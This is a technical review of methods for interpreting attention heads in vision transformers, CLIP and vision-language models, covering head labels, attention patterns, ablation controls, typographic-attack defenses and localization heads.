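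Image searches depend less on the translation. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the scores to pick a few components for a feature, then compared images by the sum of those components' untranslated contributions. For a handbag with a leopard print, searching with the components for "pattern" returned leopards, while searching with those for "fabric" returned bags in a similar glossy material. The specialization must therefore exist in the model itself. However, the paper shows only selected examples, and the researchers adjusted the number of components for each image.

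They also mean-ablated components in models classifying images from Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. A classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes when the bird and background don't match. For each model, they ablated the ten components most associated with location but not with birds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose in every model, for example from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT and from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO. This suggests that the scores find components that carry background information. The evidence would be stronger if they had also ablated ten other components for comparison.

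### Scores or labels?

The argument for scores is that components and features don't match one to one. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that many components encode the same feature, especially in models trained on ImageNet. In DeiT, a significant fraction of the components could be used to retrieve pictures of forests and beaches. In Swin and MaxViT, single components didn't respond strongly to any feature, but groups of them encoded features well. Labeling one component at a time would find no specialized components in these two models and would miss the features that the groups encode.

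Basile and colleagues found that the first principal component explains only about a tenth of a head's variance in the late layers of a supervised vision transformer and DINOv2, as in CLIP, so one label per head probably leaves out a lot in these models too.

Labels still have some advantages over scores. Scores cover only the features that someone listed, and Balasubramanian and colleagues chose their eight features and the example texts arbitrarily. None of the eight is about letters, so a head like CLIP's L22H8 would get eight unremarkable scores. TextSpan searches a much larger pool of descriptions, so it can suggest roles that no one had listed as features.

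Averaging can also give very different heads the same score. The "location" score is an average over seven texts, including "forest", "desert" and "city". A head with a correlation of 0.9 for "forest" and 0 for the other six would score about 0.13, the same as a head with a correlation of 0.13 for all seven. The label "forests" would describe the first head much better than any "location" score.

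Removing components requires choosing a cutoff. In the Waterbirds experiment, the cutoff of ten turned a continuous score into a yes-or-no classification. A reasonable approach is to use scores to choose a group of components and to reserve labels for heads whose output has one clear theme.

### Sorting heads by attention pattern

Researchers can avoid text entirely by sorting heads by where they attend, although this doesn't show what the heads copy.

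#### Local and global heads

The oldest distinction is between heads that attend nearby and heads that attend across the whole image. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured this with each head's mean attention distance. For each patch, they weighted the distance to every other patch by the attention that other patch received, then averaged the results over 5,000 images. If a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the patch itself and 0.2 on a patch 100 pixels away, the weighted distance for that patch is 20 pixels.

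In models trained on JFT-300M, a very large set of labeled images, the two lowest layers had both local and global heads, while the two highest had only global ones. Large models trained on ImageNet alone did not develop local heads in their lowest layers, and their accuracy was much lower. Local attention may be important for good performance, but a shortage of data could also have separately caused the lack of local heads and the lower accuracy.

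Mean distance is a coarse measure. A head that spreads its attention evenly and a head that always attends to one distant patch both count as global. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, made local patterns easier to distinguish by shifting each patch's attention map so that the patch was at the center, then averaging the maps. They found four kinds of local head:

| Type | Where a patch attends |
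|---|---|
| Strict | Almost entirely to itself |
| Soft | To the area around itself |
| Axial | To nearby patches along its row, its column or both |
| Offset | To a nearby point in a fixed direction, such as just above |

Walmer and colleagues found offset heads in every model they examined. A soft local head can detect that an eye is near a nose, but not that the eye is above it. Convolutional networks compare features in fixed arrangements by design, whereas a vision transformer has to learn to do this. Walmer and colleagues conclude that offset heads are necessary, but finding them in every model shows only that training reliably produces them.

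Some patterns relate to the image grid. In the first layer of an ordinary classifier with a 7 by 7 grid, Joseph found a "corner head", an "edges head" and a "modulus head", whose patterns follow the grid's corners, its borders, and its rows and columns, respectively.

#### Position-based and content-based heads

Two heads can have the same mean attention distance for different reasons. One might attend to the patch above the current one, regardless of its content, while the other attends to patches that resemble the current one. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates these cases by splitting each patch vector into an overall average, a position part and a content part. The position part is the average vector at that place in the grid over many images, minus the overall average, and the content part is what remains.

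Leaving out the overall average, the match between a query patch (p + c) and a key patch (p′ + c′) is

(p + c)ᵀM(p′ + c′) = pᵀMp′ + pᵀMc′ + cᵀMp′ + cᵀMc′

where M is the product of the head's query and key weights. The first term depends only on the two positions, the last only on content, and the middle two on both. A pure offset head would get nearly all of its variation from the first term, and a head that connects one wheel of a car to another would get it from the last.

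Both a supervised ViT-B/16 and DINOv2 had heads in all three groups (position with position, content with position, and content with content). Terms that involve content accounted for most of the total in both models. "Content" includes everything that varies from image to image, such as lighting.

In *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026) looked in DINO for a narrower type of head, one that separates objects from backgrounds. For every head, they mapped how similar the patches were to each other in their queries, keys and values, averaged the three maps, and grouped heads whose averaged maps were similar. They selected the group with the most heads from the final layer. That group also included many heads from layers 8 to 10, but left out four of the final layer's 12.

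The selection rule assumes that final-layer heads are mostly about objects, so it can't be evidence that they are. Better evidence is that the selected heads improved an existing method for finding objects without labels, raising the share of images in which it located an object correctly by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points.

#### Heads that restore position

Newer models such as DINOv3 rotate queries and keys in every layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column, instead of adding a position embedding at the start. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) switched off these rotations in the first six of 12 layers and restored them in the last six. They measured spatial structure by whether nearby patches had similar vectors, and found that later layers rebuilt between 50% and 71% of what was lost.

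To see which heads did this, they turned off the rotations in one head at a time and trained probes to predict each patch's row and column. Turning them off in head 2 of DINOv3 lowered the probes' accuracy by 9.3 points for columns and only 0.9 for rows. Head 6 of a supervised model showed the opposite pattern, with losses of 5.2 points for rows and 0.1 for columns.

"Column head" would still be a misleading label for head 2. In this experiment, "head 2" means the six heads with that number in six different layers, so the effect could come from any of them. They also play this role in a model whose early layers have been damaged. In the three classifiers tested, switching off the rotations of the most important rebuilding head lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points after the damage, but by only 0.4 to 1.2 points in the intact model. Mannes and colleagues report that the attention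 statistics they examined don't explain what these heads compute.

#### How training changes the mix

Walmer and colleagues compared six vision transformers of the same size. The models had similar patterns in their early layers, with more global attention at first and more local attention around layers 3 to 6. They differed most in the later layers:

| Training task | Models | Attention of the class token | Range of patch attention |
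|---|---|---|---|
| Predict labels or match captions | Supervised ViT, CLIP | Scattered patches in patterns that repeat across heads | Global |
| Match views of the same image | DINO, MoCo | The main object, usually near the center | Global |
| Reconstruct hidden parts of the image | MAE, BEiT | Varied, covering more of the image | Local and global |

The repeating patterns have no obvious spatial meaning, so attention maps are a poor guide to what CLIP's late heads do. MAE and BEiT have to reconstruct every part of the image, which may explain why their late heads remain varied.

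*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* also shows an effect of training in its comparison of the supervised model and DINOv2. DINOv2 relied more than the supervised model on combinations of content and position in every layer. A probe also predicted a patch's position more accurately from DINOv2's middle layers (5 to 8), although accuracy fell to about 20% in the deepest layers of both models.

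Published models differ in their training data as well as their training task, so these comparisons can't isolate the cause. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) avoided this problem by training the same model on the same images with different losses. With DINOv2's usual loss, the 16 heads of the last layer mostly attended to the center of the image and resembled each other.

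The researchers then added two terms to the loss. For the first, they drew a random box in each image, kept only the last-layer heads that attended most to the box, and trained the model to match a second network's output for the box alone. The other term did the same for the area outside the box. The first term led different heads to attend to different regions, and the other led some heads to avoid the center. Using both raised the overlap between attention maps and object outlines from 63.7% to 67.3% but made classification slightly worse.

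The training schedule can also affect which layers attend locally. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained 24-layer models either at full depth throughout or by starting with four layers and repeatedly inserting copies of existing ones. In DINOv3, attention was most local around layer 11 in the full-depth models, but around layers 3 to 6 in the grown models. In the grown MAE models, attention followed a repeating four-layer cycle, with global attention in the first layer of each group and the most local attention in the third. This cycle persisted after much longer training at full depth.

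The models that grew performed about as well as the others, or better, on most tasks, so the same architecture can work well with its local and global attention in different places. These measurements average over whole layers, so they don't show how individual heads changed.

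## Testing a head label

A head label is a guess, usually based on a short list of texts. The weakest test is to check whether the texts agree with each other. A more informative test is to remove the head and see whether the model's behavior changes as the label suggests. The strongest evidence comes from using the label to predict what will happen on images that weren't used to choose it.

### Agreement among a head's descriptions

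In 2024, Madasu and colleagues ran TextSpan, which describes each head with a list of texts, on the last four layers of six CLIP models. They labeled five heads by hand, gave these examples to ChatGPT, and had it label the rest. They then gave each model two scores. The entanglement score is the average frequency with which heads share a label, and it is 0 if every head has its own label. The association score is the share of heads for which at least three texts match the label. Madasu and colleagues judged these matches by hand.

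In 2025, Madasu and colleagues introduced the Concept Consistency Score, which is the number of a head's first five texts that match its label. A text counts as a match only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet all accept it. For example, head L21H6 is labeled "Professions", but its texts are about Italian pizzerias, a motorsport race, street fashion, an animal trainer and a leg. Only the animal trainer clearly fits, so the head is in the lowest group, which has scores of 0 or 1.

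The table shows the results of both studies. The last two columns are the shares of heads with a Concept Consistency Score of at least 3 and of exactly 5.

| Model | Training data | Entanglement | Association | Consistency 3 or more | Consistency 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B-32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B-16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 35% | 79% | 21% |
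| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L-14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 56% | 84% | 33% |

The two large models have the lowest entanglement and the highest association, and Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are easier to interpret. (Their text also describes OpenAI's large model as more entangled than its small ones, but their own figures show the opposite.)

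The association column and the "3 or more" column apply the same criterion to the same six models, but their results differ widely. For ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B, people found three matching texts for 17% of heads, while language models found them for 77%. The second figure required three judges to agree, which should have made it lower than the first. Broad labels may explain part of the gap. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, for instance, two of the ten heads with a perfect score are labeled "Visual", which fits any description of an image.

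Madasu and colleagues compared the language models' judgments of 100 texts with those of one of the paper's authors. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was between 0.81 and 0.83. The language models can therefore judge whether a text fits a label, but this agreement doesn't show whether the label is informative.

Entanglement also depends on how the labels are worded. If ChatGPT had split "locations" into "cities" and "landscapes", the score would have fallen without any change in the model. A head with a jumbled list can also lower the score, because it may get an odd label that no other head has. Two heads with the same label may still do different things, as the color heads L22H10 and L22H11 seem to.

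These scores compare texts with labels, so a head could get a perfect score even if the model made no use of it.

### Removing location heads

If some heads encode where a picture was taken, removing them should make CLIP rely less on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this by having CLIP classify birds as waterbirds or landbirds on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds.

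They labeled the heads by hand from the TextSpan lists. They then replaced the direct contributions of the heads labeled "geolocation" or "image-location" with averages and classified the birds without further training. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background is hardest for the model. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and kept the best result.

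| Model | Unchanged | Location heads removed | Best of five random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L-14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H-14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

Accuracy over all the images rose too, from 73.1% to 84.2% in ViT-L and by about seven points in the other two models.

In ViT-L, the best of five random removals raised worst-group accuracy by ten points, so an improvement alone is weak evidence for a label. Removing the location heads did much better in ViT-L, but beat the random removals by only about five or six points in the other two models. Using the best of five makes the comparison harder for the labeled heads. However, Gandelsman and colleagues don't report which layers the random heads came from or how many location heads they removed. If they drew the random heads from the whole network, most would have been early heads with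 almost no direct contribution, which would make the comparison easier.

The results for each combination show what the removal cost:

| Model | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
| ViT-H-14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

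All three models got worse at recognizing waterbirds on water, by 7.5 points in ViT-H. One would expect this if the heads carry information about the background, because the water had been a useful clue for those images.

Worst-group accuracy in ViT-H suffers both from reliance on the background and from the model's tendency to mistake waterbirds for landbirds even on water, so the small gain there doesn't by itself show that the labels are wrong. To isolate the effect of the background, we can subtract each kind of bird's accuracy on the wrong background from its accuracy on the right one, then average the two differences. Removing the location heads roughly halves this average in all three models, from about 37 to 18 points in both ViT-B and ViT-L and from 29 to 15 in ViT-H. There are no such figures for the random removals, so removing other heads might have produced some of this reduction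 too.

The experiment tests the location heads only as a group, so it doesn't show whether a head whose texts name countries helps CLIP distinguish water from land, or whether only the heads for kinds of place do.

#### Removing directions instead of heads

Gentile and colleagues reran the experiment on ViT-L with zero-ablation. They also tried a narrower change using SITH, their method for describing single directions in a head's weights. They set the strength of each direction related to backgrounds to zero and left the rest of the head unchanged.

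| What they removed | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions (average of five runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Location heads found with TextSpan | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background directions found with SITH | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing directions worked only 2.6 points better than removing whole heads, which fits the idea that location heads also write something useful. But the results for TextSpan's heads differ by more than that between the original experiment (72.9%) and the rerun (68.0%), and the main known difference between the two experiments is the method of ablation. The 45.1% for random directions is an average, so it isn't comparable with the 57.7% for the best of five random sets of heads.

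### Removing heads with consistent descriptions

Madasu and colleagues tested whether the Concept Consistency Score identifies important heads by removing heads from each of the six CLIP models. They set the attention weights to zero in all heads with a score of 5 and, separately, in all heads with a score of 0 or 1. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The numbers of heads are calculated from the published shares.

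| Model | High-score heads | Low-score heads | Unchanged | Without high-score heads | Without low-score heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32, OpenAI | 8 | 4 | 65.1% | 56.1% | 62.4% |
| ViT-B-32, DataComp | 11 | 8 | 55.0% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| ViT-B-16, OpenAI | 10 | 4 | 68.2% | 51.7% | 65.4% |
| ViT-B-16, LAION-2B | 13 | 6 | 76.9% | 65.6% | 72.5% |
| ViT-L-14, OpenAI | 16 | 11 | 78.3% | 75.7% | 77.6% |
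| ViT-L-14, LAION-2B | 21 | 3 | 83.4% | 80.1% | 83.3% |

Removing the high-score heads did more damage in every model, but there were also more of them, seven times as many in the last row. Madasu and colleagues therefore also removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the high-score group. Averaged over five draws, this did less damage than removing the high-score heads.

The heads' position in the network could still explain this result. In OpenAI's ViT-B-16, which lost the most accuracy, six of the ten high-score heads are in the final layer. Late heads contribute more directly to the output, so removing them could lower accuracy more whether or not their descriptions are consistent. To rule this out, the random heads would need to come from the same layers as the high-score heads.

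The pattern has exceptions. On CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset with ten categories, removing the six low-score heads of ViT-B-16 trained on LAION-2B lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 75.4%, while removing the 13 high-score heads lowered it only to 78.9%. On a dataset of pets, removing the high-score heads slightly improved both large models.

#### Matching the label to the task

A better test of a label is to remove only the heads that have it and measure performance on a matching task. Madasu and colleagues removed the location heads of ViT-B-16 and tested the model on identifying the country where each photograph was taken. Accuracy fell from 22.8% to 14.1%. Removing all ten high-score heads lowered it to 10.7%, so the location heads account for most of that loss. Only one of the ten, L11H6, has the label "Locations". If it was the only head removed, it has a large effect on the task.

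A similar comparison for objects is less convincing. In ViT-B-32, removing the object heads lowered accuracy on a task about objects from 87.6% to 86.0%. Removing the location heads lowered it to 87.0%, and removing the color heads lowered it to 87.2%. But in both versions of this model, more high-score heads are labeled "Objects" than have either of the other two labels, so the larger drop may only reflect the larger number of heads.

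#### Effects on measured bias

Madasu and colleagues also tested whether the high-score heads contribute to social bias. They compared photographs of faces with neutral texts for 104 occupations, such as "A photo of biologist". For the top 900 results, they calculated MaxSkew, which reflects how far the most overrepresented group exceeds its expected share.

Removing the high-score heads lowered gender skew in all six models, by 0.1 to 3.9 points. Race skew fell in five models, by 0.9 to 9.1 points, but rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L, from 59.3 to 59.8. Madasu and colleagues describe a paradox in which the heads that matter most for performance also contribute most to bias.

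A simpler explanation is that damaging a model makes it rank faces more randomly, which reduces the skew. Racial skew fell most, from 64.6 to 55.6, in OpenAI's ViT-B-16, which also lost the most accuracy on CIFAR-100. To show that these particular heads carry the bias, one would have to remove other heads that lower accuracy equally and find that the skew stays higher. Madasu and colleagues do not report removing random heads in the bias tests.

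### Predicting the effect of text in images

If certain heads read text in images, suppressing them should protect CLIP from misleading words and leave its accuracy on ordinary photographs unchanged. We can test this prediction on pictures that weren't used to find the heads. Hufe and colleagues protected CLIP from these typographic attacks by removing heads that attend to text. But a head can attend to text without copying much from it, so two later papers, both from 2026, also consider what the heads copy.

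#### Scoring heads with random directions

The earlier paper, published in July, is by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They added words to the margins of 1,280 ImageNet photographs, so they knew which patches contained text. For each head in the last fifth of the network, they drew many random directions in the space of the head's output, 16 for each dimension. They then calculated how much slightly more attention to each patch would increase the output along each direction:

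attribution of patch j = αⱼ(vⱼ − m)

Here αⱼ is the attention weight, vⱼ is the patch's value along the direction, and m is the attention-weighted average of these values over all positions. A patch gets a positive attribution if its value is above m.

For example, suppose the class token puts a weight of 0.5 on a patch with text and 0.25 on each of two patches showing a cat. If the patches' values are 4, 4 and 0, their weighted average is 3, so the attributions are 0.5, 0.25 and −0.75. The method replaces negative attributions with 0, which leaves 0.5 for the text patch and an average of 0.125 for the cat patches. The text score is the text average divided by the sum of the two averages, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8.

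A head's score is the average over all directions and images. Liu and colleagues selected heads whose scores exceeded their layer's average by a set margin, one standard deviation by default. In these heads, they redirected all of the class token's attention to itself, so the heads copied nothing from the image patches.

Liu and colleagues compare the random directions to lottery tickets, because some should line up with the concept of written text if enough are drawn. But the score averages over all the directions, including the many that don't line up with it. For a random direction, the expected positive attribution of a patch is proportional to its attention weight times the distance between its value vector and the head's output. The score therefore probably measures how strongly text patches influence the head, rather than whether the head has a direction that represents text. This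 would explain why results barely changed when the researchers drew new random directions.

The main test used 5,000 other ImageNet pictures. An image-editing model had added misleading words to them, on things like neon signs, billboards and metal plates. The table shows how often CLIP named the object and how often it named the written word instead. The last column is accuracy on ordinary pictures.

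| Model | Named the object | Named the written word | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 54.6 → 74.2 | 33.0 → 7.1 | 74.8 → 74.2 |
| ViT-L/14 | 58.2 → 74.9 | 32.9 → 12.1 | 80.0 → 79.8 |
| ViT-H/14 | 56.6 → 79.1 | 36.9 → 9.5 | 83.8 → 82.9 |
| ViT-g/14 | 57.0 → 76.4 | 36.4 → 12.7 | 83.8 → 83.3 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 62.3 → 80.6 | 31.0 → 8.9 | 85.3 → 84.6 |

Object accuracy also rose on three smaller datasets, two of which show everyday objects with sticky notes. On the largest, which has 1,000 images, accuracy rose by 12 to 23 points. The prediction therefore held for text that looks quite different from words in a margin.

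Fairly few heads are needed. In ViT-H, the default threshold selected 15 heads and raised accuracy on the 1,000-image dataset from 53.4% to 76.3%. A stricter threshold selected only four heads, and accuracy still rose to 66.5%. However, Liu and colleagues report no random-head control, so these results alone don't show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right heads.

#### Scoring heads with learned features

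In November 2026, the same group filled this gap in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* by replacing the random directions with learned features. For each late attention layer, they trained a network that turns the output of every head into a long list of features. Each feature belongs to a single head, and at most 128 can be active at once across the layer.

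A second score uses the features and needs no added text. For each feature, the researchers collect the images that activate it most and calculate their average similarity according to CLIP. This clarity score is high if the images all show Siamese cats, and low if they show a bottle label, a clock face and a watermark, which have little in common except writing. The researchers treat heads with unusually low average clarity as text heads.

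Across the five models, average accuracy on the pictures with added words rose from 57.7% to 75.3% with the clarity score and to 76.7% with the text score. The July method had reached 77.0%, so the learned features didn't improve on it. Their main advantage is that the clarity score can find text heads from ordinary, unlabeled photographs.

#### Would other heads have worked?

For each model, the researchers drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each the same size as the set they had chosen using the clarity score. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points.

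| Model | Misleading text: selected heads | Misleading text: random average | Misleading text: best random set | Ordinary pictures: selected heads | Ordinary pictures: random average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
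| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

In every model, suppressing the selected heads helped more than suppressing any of the 20 random sets, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG. Some random sets also helped a lot, probably because they included text heads. The difference was clearest on ordinary pictures, where suppressing random heads usually did much more harm. Together, these results are good evidence that the selected heads handle text in particular and are not just important in general.

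A high clarity score is a much less reliable guide to what a single head does than to what the whole group does. The researchers also suppressed each late head alone and ranked the heads by how much this helped on pictures with misleading text. The rank correlation with the clarity score was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 in ViT-H/14.

#### Do the heads read?

The label "text-reading" may be too strong. When the researchers replaced the words in the margins with scrambled letter shapes, the text score ranked the heads in almost the same order in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and in a similar order in ViT-H/14 (0.79). The heads seem to respond to anything that looks like writing, whether or not it forms a word.

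Another control used margins without any writing. In ViT-H/14, head rankings based on these margins were only weakly related to which heads mattered for misleading text. In ViT-B/16, however, plain or blank margins predicted which heads mattered almost as well as words did. Some of the heads selected in the smaller model may therefore respond to image borders in general, which a test using only words would have missed.

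The clarity score is less reliable when the images used for scoring share words. When the researchers added words from a set of five to these images, the score's correlation with the effects of single heads fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to 0 in ViT-H/14. CLIP treats two unrelated pictures as similar if they contain the same word, so features that respond to text no longer received low clarity scores. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was not trained on captions, solved the problem.

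#### Side effects

Suppressing the selected heads lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by an average of 1.0 point with the clarity score and 0.4 with the text score. To reduce this loss, the researchers recorded how long each selected head's output vector usually is on pictures without text, and suppressed the head only when its output was unusually long. This cut the average loss with the clarity score from 1.0 to 0.2 points, and the loss in ViT-bigG from 3.3 to 0.4. Accuracy on the pictures with added words fell from 75.3% to 74.8%.

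Neither paper measures how well CLIP can still read with these heads suppressed when the task requires reading, such as searching for photographs of a particular street sign. That would be useful to know before suppressing the heads in practice. It would also test the label, because CLIP should get clearly worse at such tasks if the heads process text. CLIP does name the written word less often when they are suppressed, which is consistent with the label, but in those tests it could name an object instead.

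### A checklist of controls

Most of the doubts about the experiments above come from a missing comparison. Four controls would resolve many of them:

- **Random heads from the same layers.** This rules out the possibility that removing any heads at that depth would have the same effect. The random sets should be as large as the labeled group, and there should be enough of them to show the full range of results. In ViT-B/16, the 20 random sets lowered accuracy on misleading text by 5.1 points on average, but the best one raised it by 11.8.
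- **An unrelated task.** This rules out general damage. If removing "location" heads hurts the naming of countries and the naming of foods equally, the heads are important but the label is unsupported. It also helps to remove heads with an unrelated label and repeat the original task, with the same number of heads each time.
- **A second image set.** This rules out a label that depends on the particular pictures used to find it. The new pictures should differ in more than their source. For text heads, that meant testing on sticky notes and neon signs after scoring on printed margins. For location heads, it could mean backgrounds other than water and land.
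- **A second text pool.** This rules out a label that only reflects which texts were available. The new pool should come from a different source, and the same head should get the same label from both. The comparison of pools by Gandelsman and colleagues measured only overall accuracy.

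## Finding the heads that locate what the text refers to

Visual grounding is the task of finding the part of an image that a phrase describes, such as "the man in the red shirt". A large vision-language model (LVLM) can attempt this by writing the coordinates of a box as text. Kang and colleagues instead read the attention weights of a few heads in its language model, which they call localization heads. Three of these heads are enough to produce boxes about as accurate as those of some models trained specifically for grounding. It is much less clear whether an LVLM relies on these heads when it answers a question.

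### How to select localization heads

The selection uses 1,000 images from the training set of RefCOCO, a collection of photographs with short phrases that each refer to one object. It doesn't use the true positions of the objects. The steps are:

1. Run the model on an image and its phrase, and record each head's attention from the last text token to every image token. The last token can draw on the whole phrase, so Kang and colleagues let it stand for the phrase.
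2. Add up these weights to get the head's attention sum. Keep only the heads above a threshold, which is 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.
3. For each image, calculate the spatial entropy of the remaining heads, which measures how scattered their attention is. Note the ten heads with the lowest values.
4. Count how often each head is among the ten, and keep the three heads with the highest counts.

Most heads have a low attention sum. If we sort the heads by their average sum and plot the values, the threshold is the point where the curve bends most sharply. Kang and colleagues leave out the first two layers because early layers are known to work differently from the rest.

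The top two heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B are L14H24 and L14H13. Kang and colleagues number layers and heads from one, so in the zero-based numbering of the CLIP papers these would be L13H23 and L13H12.

#### Calculating spatial entropy

Kang and colleagues arrange a head's attention weights in the same grid as the image patches and mark every patch whose weight is above the average. Marked patches that touch, even at a corner, form a group. If P is a group's share of all the marked patches, the spatial entropy is

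H = −Σ P log P

where the sum is over the groups. Suppose a head has eight marked patches, six in one group and two in another. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, so the entropy is −(0.75 × ln 0.75 + 0.25 × ln 0.25) = 0.56. If all eight patches form one group, the entropy is 0. If they form four groups of two, it is ln 4, or 1.39.

The paper gives the range of this measure as 0 to 1, but the last example exceeds 1, so the formula needs normalization. One option is to divide by the logarithm of the largest number of separate groups that could fit in the grid, which is 144 for a 24 by 24 grid. This would divide every value by 4.97 and leave the ranking of the heads unchanged, so the mistake doesn't affect the selection.

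#### What low entropy can't show

Low entropy shows that attention forms one clump, but not that the clump is in the right place. A head that always attends to the bottom left corner has an entropy of 0, and so does a head whose marked patches cover half the image in one piece.

This problem arises in practice because of attention sinks, which are image tokens that attract high attention whatever the text is about. A single sink can raise the average weight so much that only the sink is above average, which again gives an entropy of 0. For this reason, *Beyond Static Cropping* (2026) criticizes treating high, concentrated attention as a sign of grounding. It proposes comparing a head's attention with and without the question to see whether the question changes where the head attends.

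In a separate check against the true outlines of the objects, heads with higher counts overlapped more with the object that the phrase described, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. This is better evidence that the selected heads follow the text than the argument by Kang and colleagues that counting over many images ensures it, because a head that always attends to the same corner would also get a high count. The selection is also stable, since the same three heads ranked highest with other reasonable thresholds and when the researchers counted anywhere from the lowest one to the lowest 14 heads.

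### From attention maps to boxes and masks

To locate an object in a new image, Kang and colleagues run the model on the image and the phrase and take the attention maps of the three heads. They blur each map slightly to reduce noise, add the maps, and mark the patches where the summed attention is above average. The smallest rectangle around the largest marked region is the predicted box.

To get a mask that outlines the object pixel by pixel, they give this box to a separate model, SAM (Segment Anything Model). The attention heads therefore determine which object the mask covers, and SAM determines the mask's exact shape.

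A predicted box usually counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half the area the two boxes cover together. For example, if both boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted one is 30 pixels too far to the left, they share 7,000 of the 13,000 pixels they cover, a ratio of 0.54, so the box is correct. At 40 pixels, the ratio would be 0.43 and the box would be wrong. For masks, the score is the total overlap across all images divided by the total area covered by the predicted and true masks together.

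The table shows results on the validation images of RefCOCO, whose phrases have 3.6 words on average, and RefCOCOg, whose phrases have 8.4.

| Model | Boxes, RefCOCO | Boxes, RefCOCOg | Masks, RefCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 73.2 | 65.2 | 56.3 |
| Mini-Gemini-2B | 74.0 | 65.1 | 59.8 |
| InternVL-6B | 85.2 | 81.1 | 62.1 |
| Yi-VL-6B | 85.1 | 80.5 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 85.3 | 81.1 | 73.9 |
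| ShareGPT4V-7B | 86.1 | 82.4 | 73.5 |
| LLaVA-7B | 80.3 | 77.5 | 65.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.5 | 82.3 | 74.2 |
| LLaVA-13B | 82.8 | 79.8 | 66.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 87.2 | 84.3 | 76.1 |

Shikra-7B, an LVLM fine-tuned to output coordinates, scores 87.0 on RefCOCO and 82.3 on RefCOCOg, almost the same as the scores from LLaVA-1.5-7B's heads. The best fine-tuned LVLM in the comparison, CogVLM-17B, scores 92.8 and 89.8.

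Kang and colleagues also report large gains over earlier training-free methods. This holds on RefCOCO, where the best of those methods, GroundVLP, scores 65.0, but on RefCOCOg GroundVLP scores 74.7 and beats the two smallest LVLMs by more than nine points. The new method is "training-free" only in the sense that it adds no training. Kang and colleagues think the LVLMs may have learned to locate objects from box coordinates in their original training data.

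InternVL-6B and DeepSeek-VL-7B have nearly identical box accuracy, and SAM draws the outlines for both, but their mask scores differ by almost 12 points. One possible reason is that InternVL's boxes fit more loosely. A loose box can still pass the 0.5 test but give SAM a worse starting point.

The method also works on phrases that require some reasoning, such as a request to find the item someone would use to hold liquid. On a test set of such phrases, LLaVA-1.5-7B's heads score 48.7, compared with 48.8 for LISA-7B, an LVLM trained to produce masks.

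### Which parts of the method matter

Kang and colleagues varied the number of heads and measured mask quality on RefCOCO for all ten models.

| Number of heads | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 |
| 2 | 66.0 |
| 3 | 67.1 |
| 4 | 66.6 |
| 5 | 58.9 |

The paper reports 65.4 for four heads, but its figures for the ten models average 66.6. A single head does nearly as well as three. Adding a fifth head lowers the score in every model, by almost eight points on average. Kang and colleagues suggest that further heads add noise or redundancy. Noise is the more likely explanation because redundant heads should barely affect the score, though it is odd that the noise would start at the fifth head in all ten models when they have different numbers of heads.

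They also tested LLaVA-1.5-13B with only one of the two criteria, and with three heads chosen separately for each image instead of the same three every time. The table shows box accuracy on RefCOCO.

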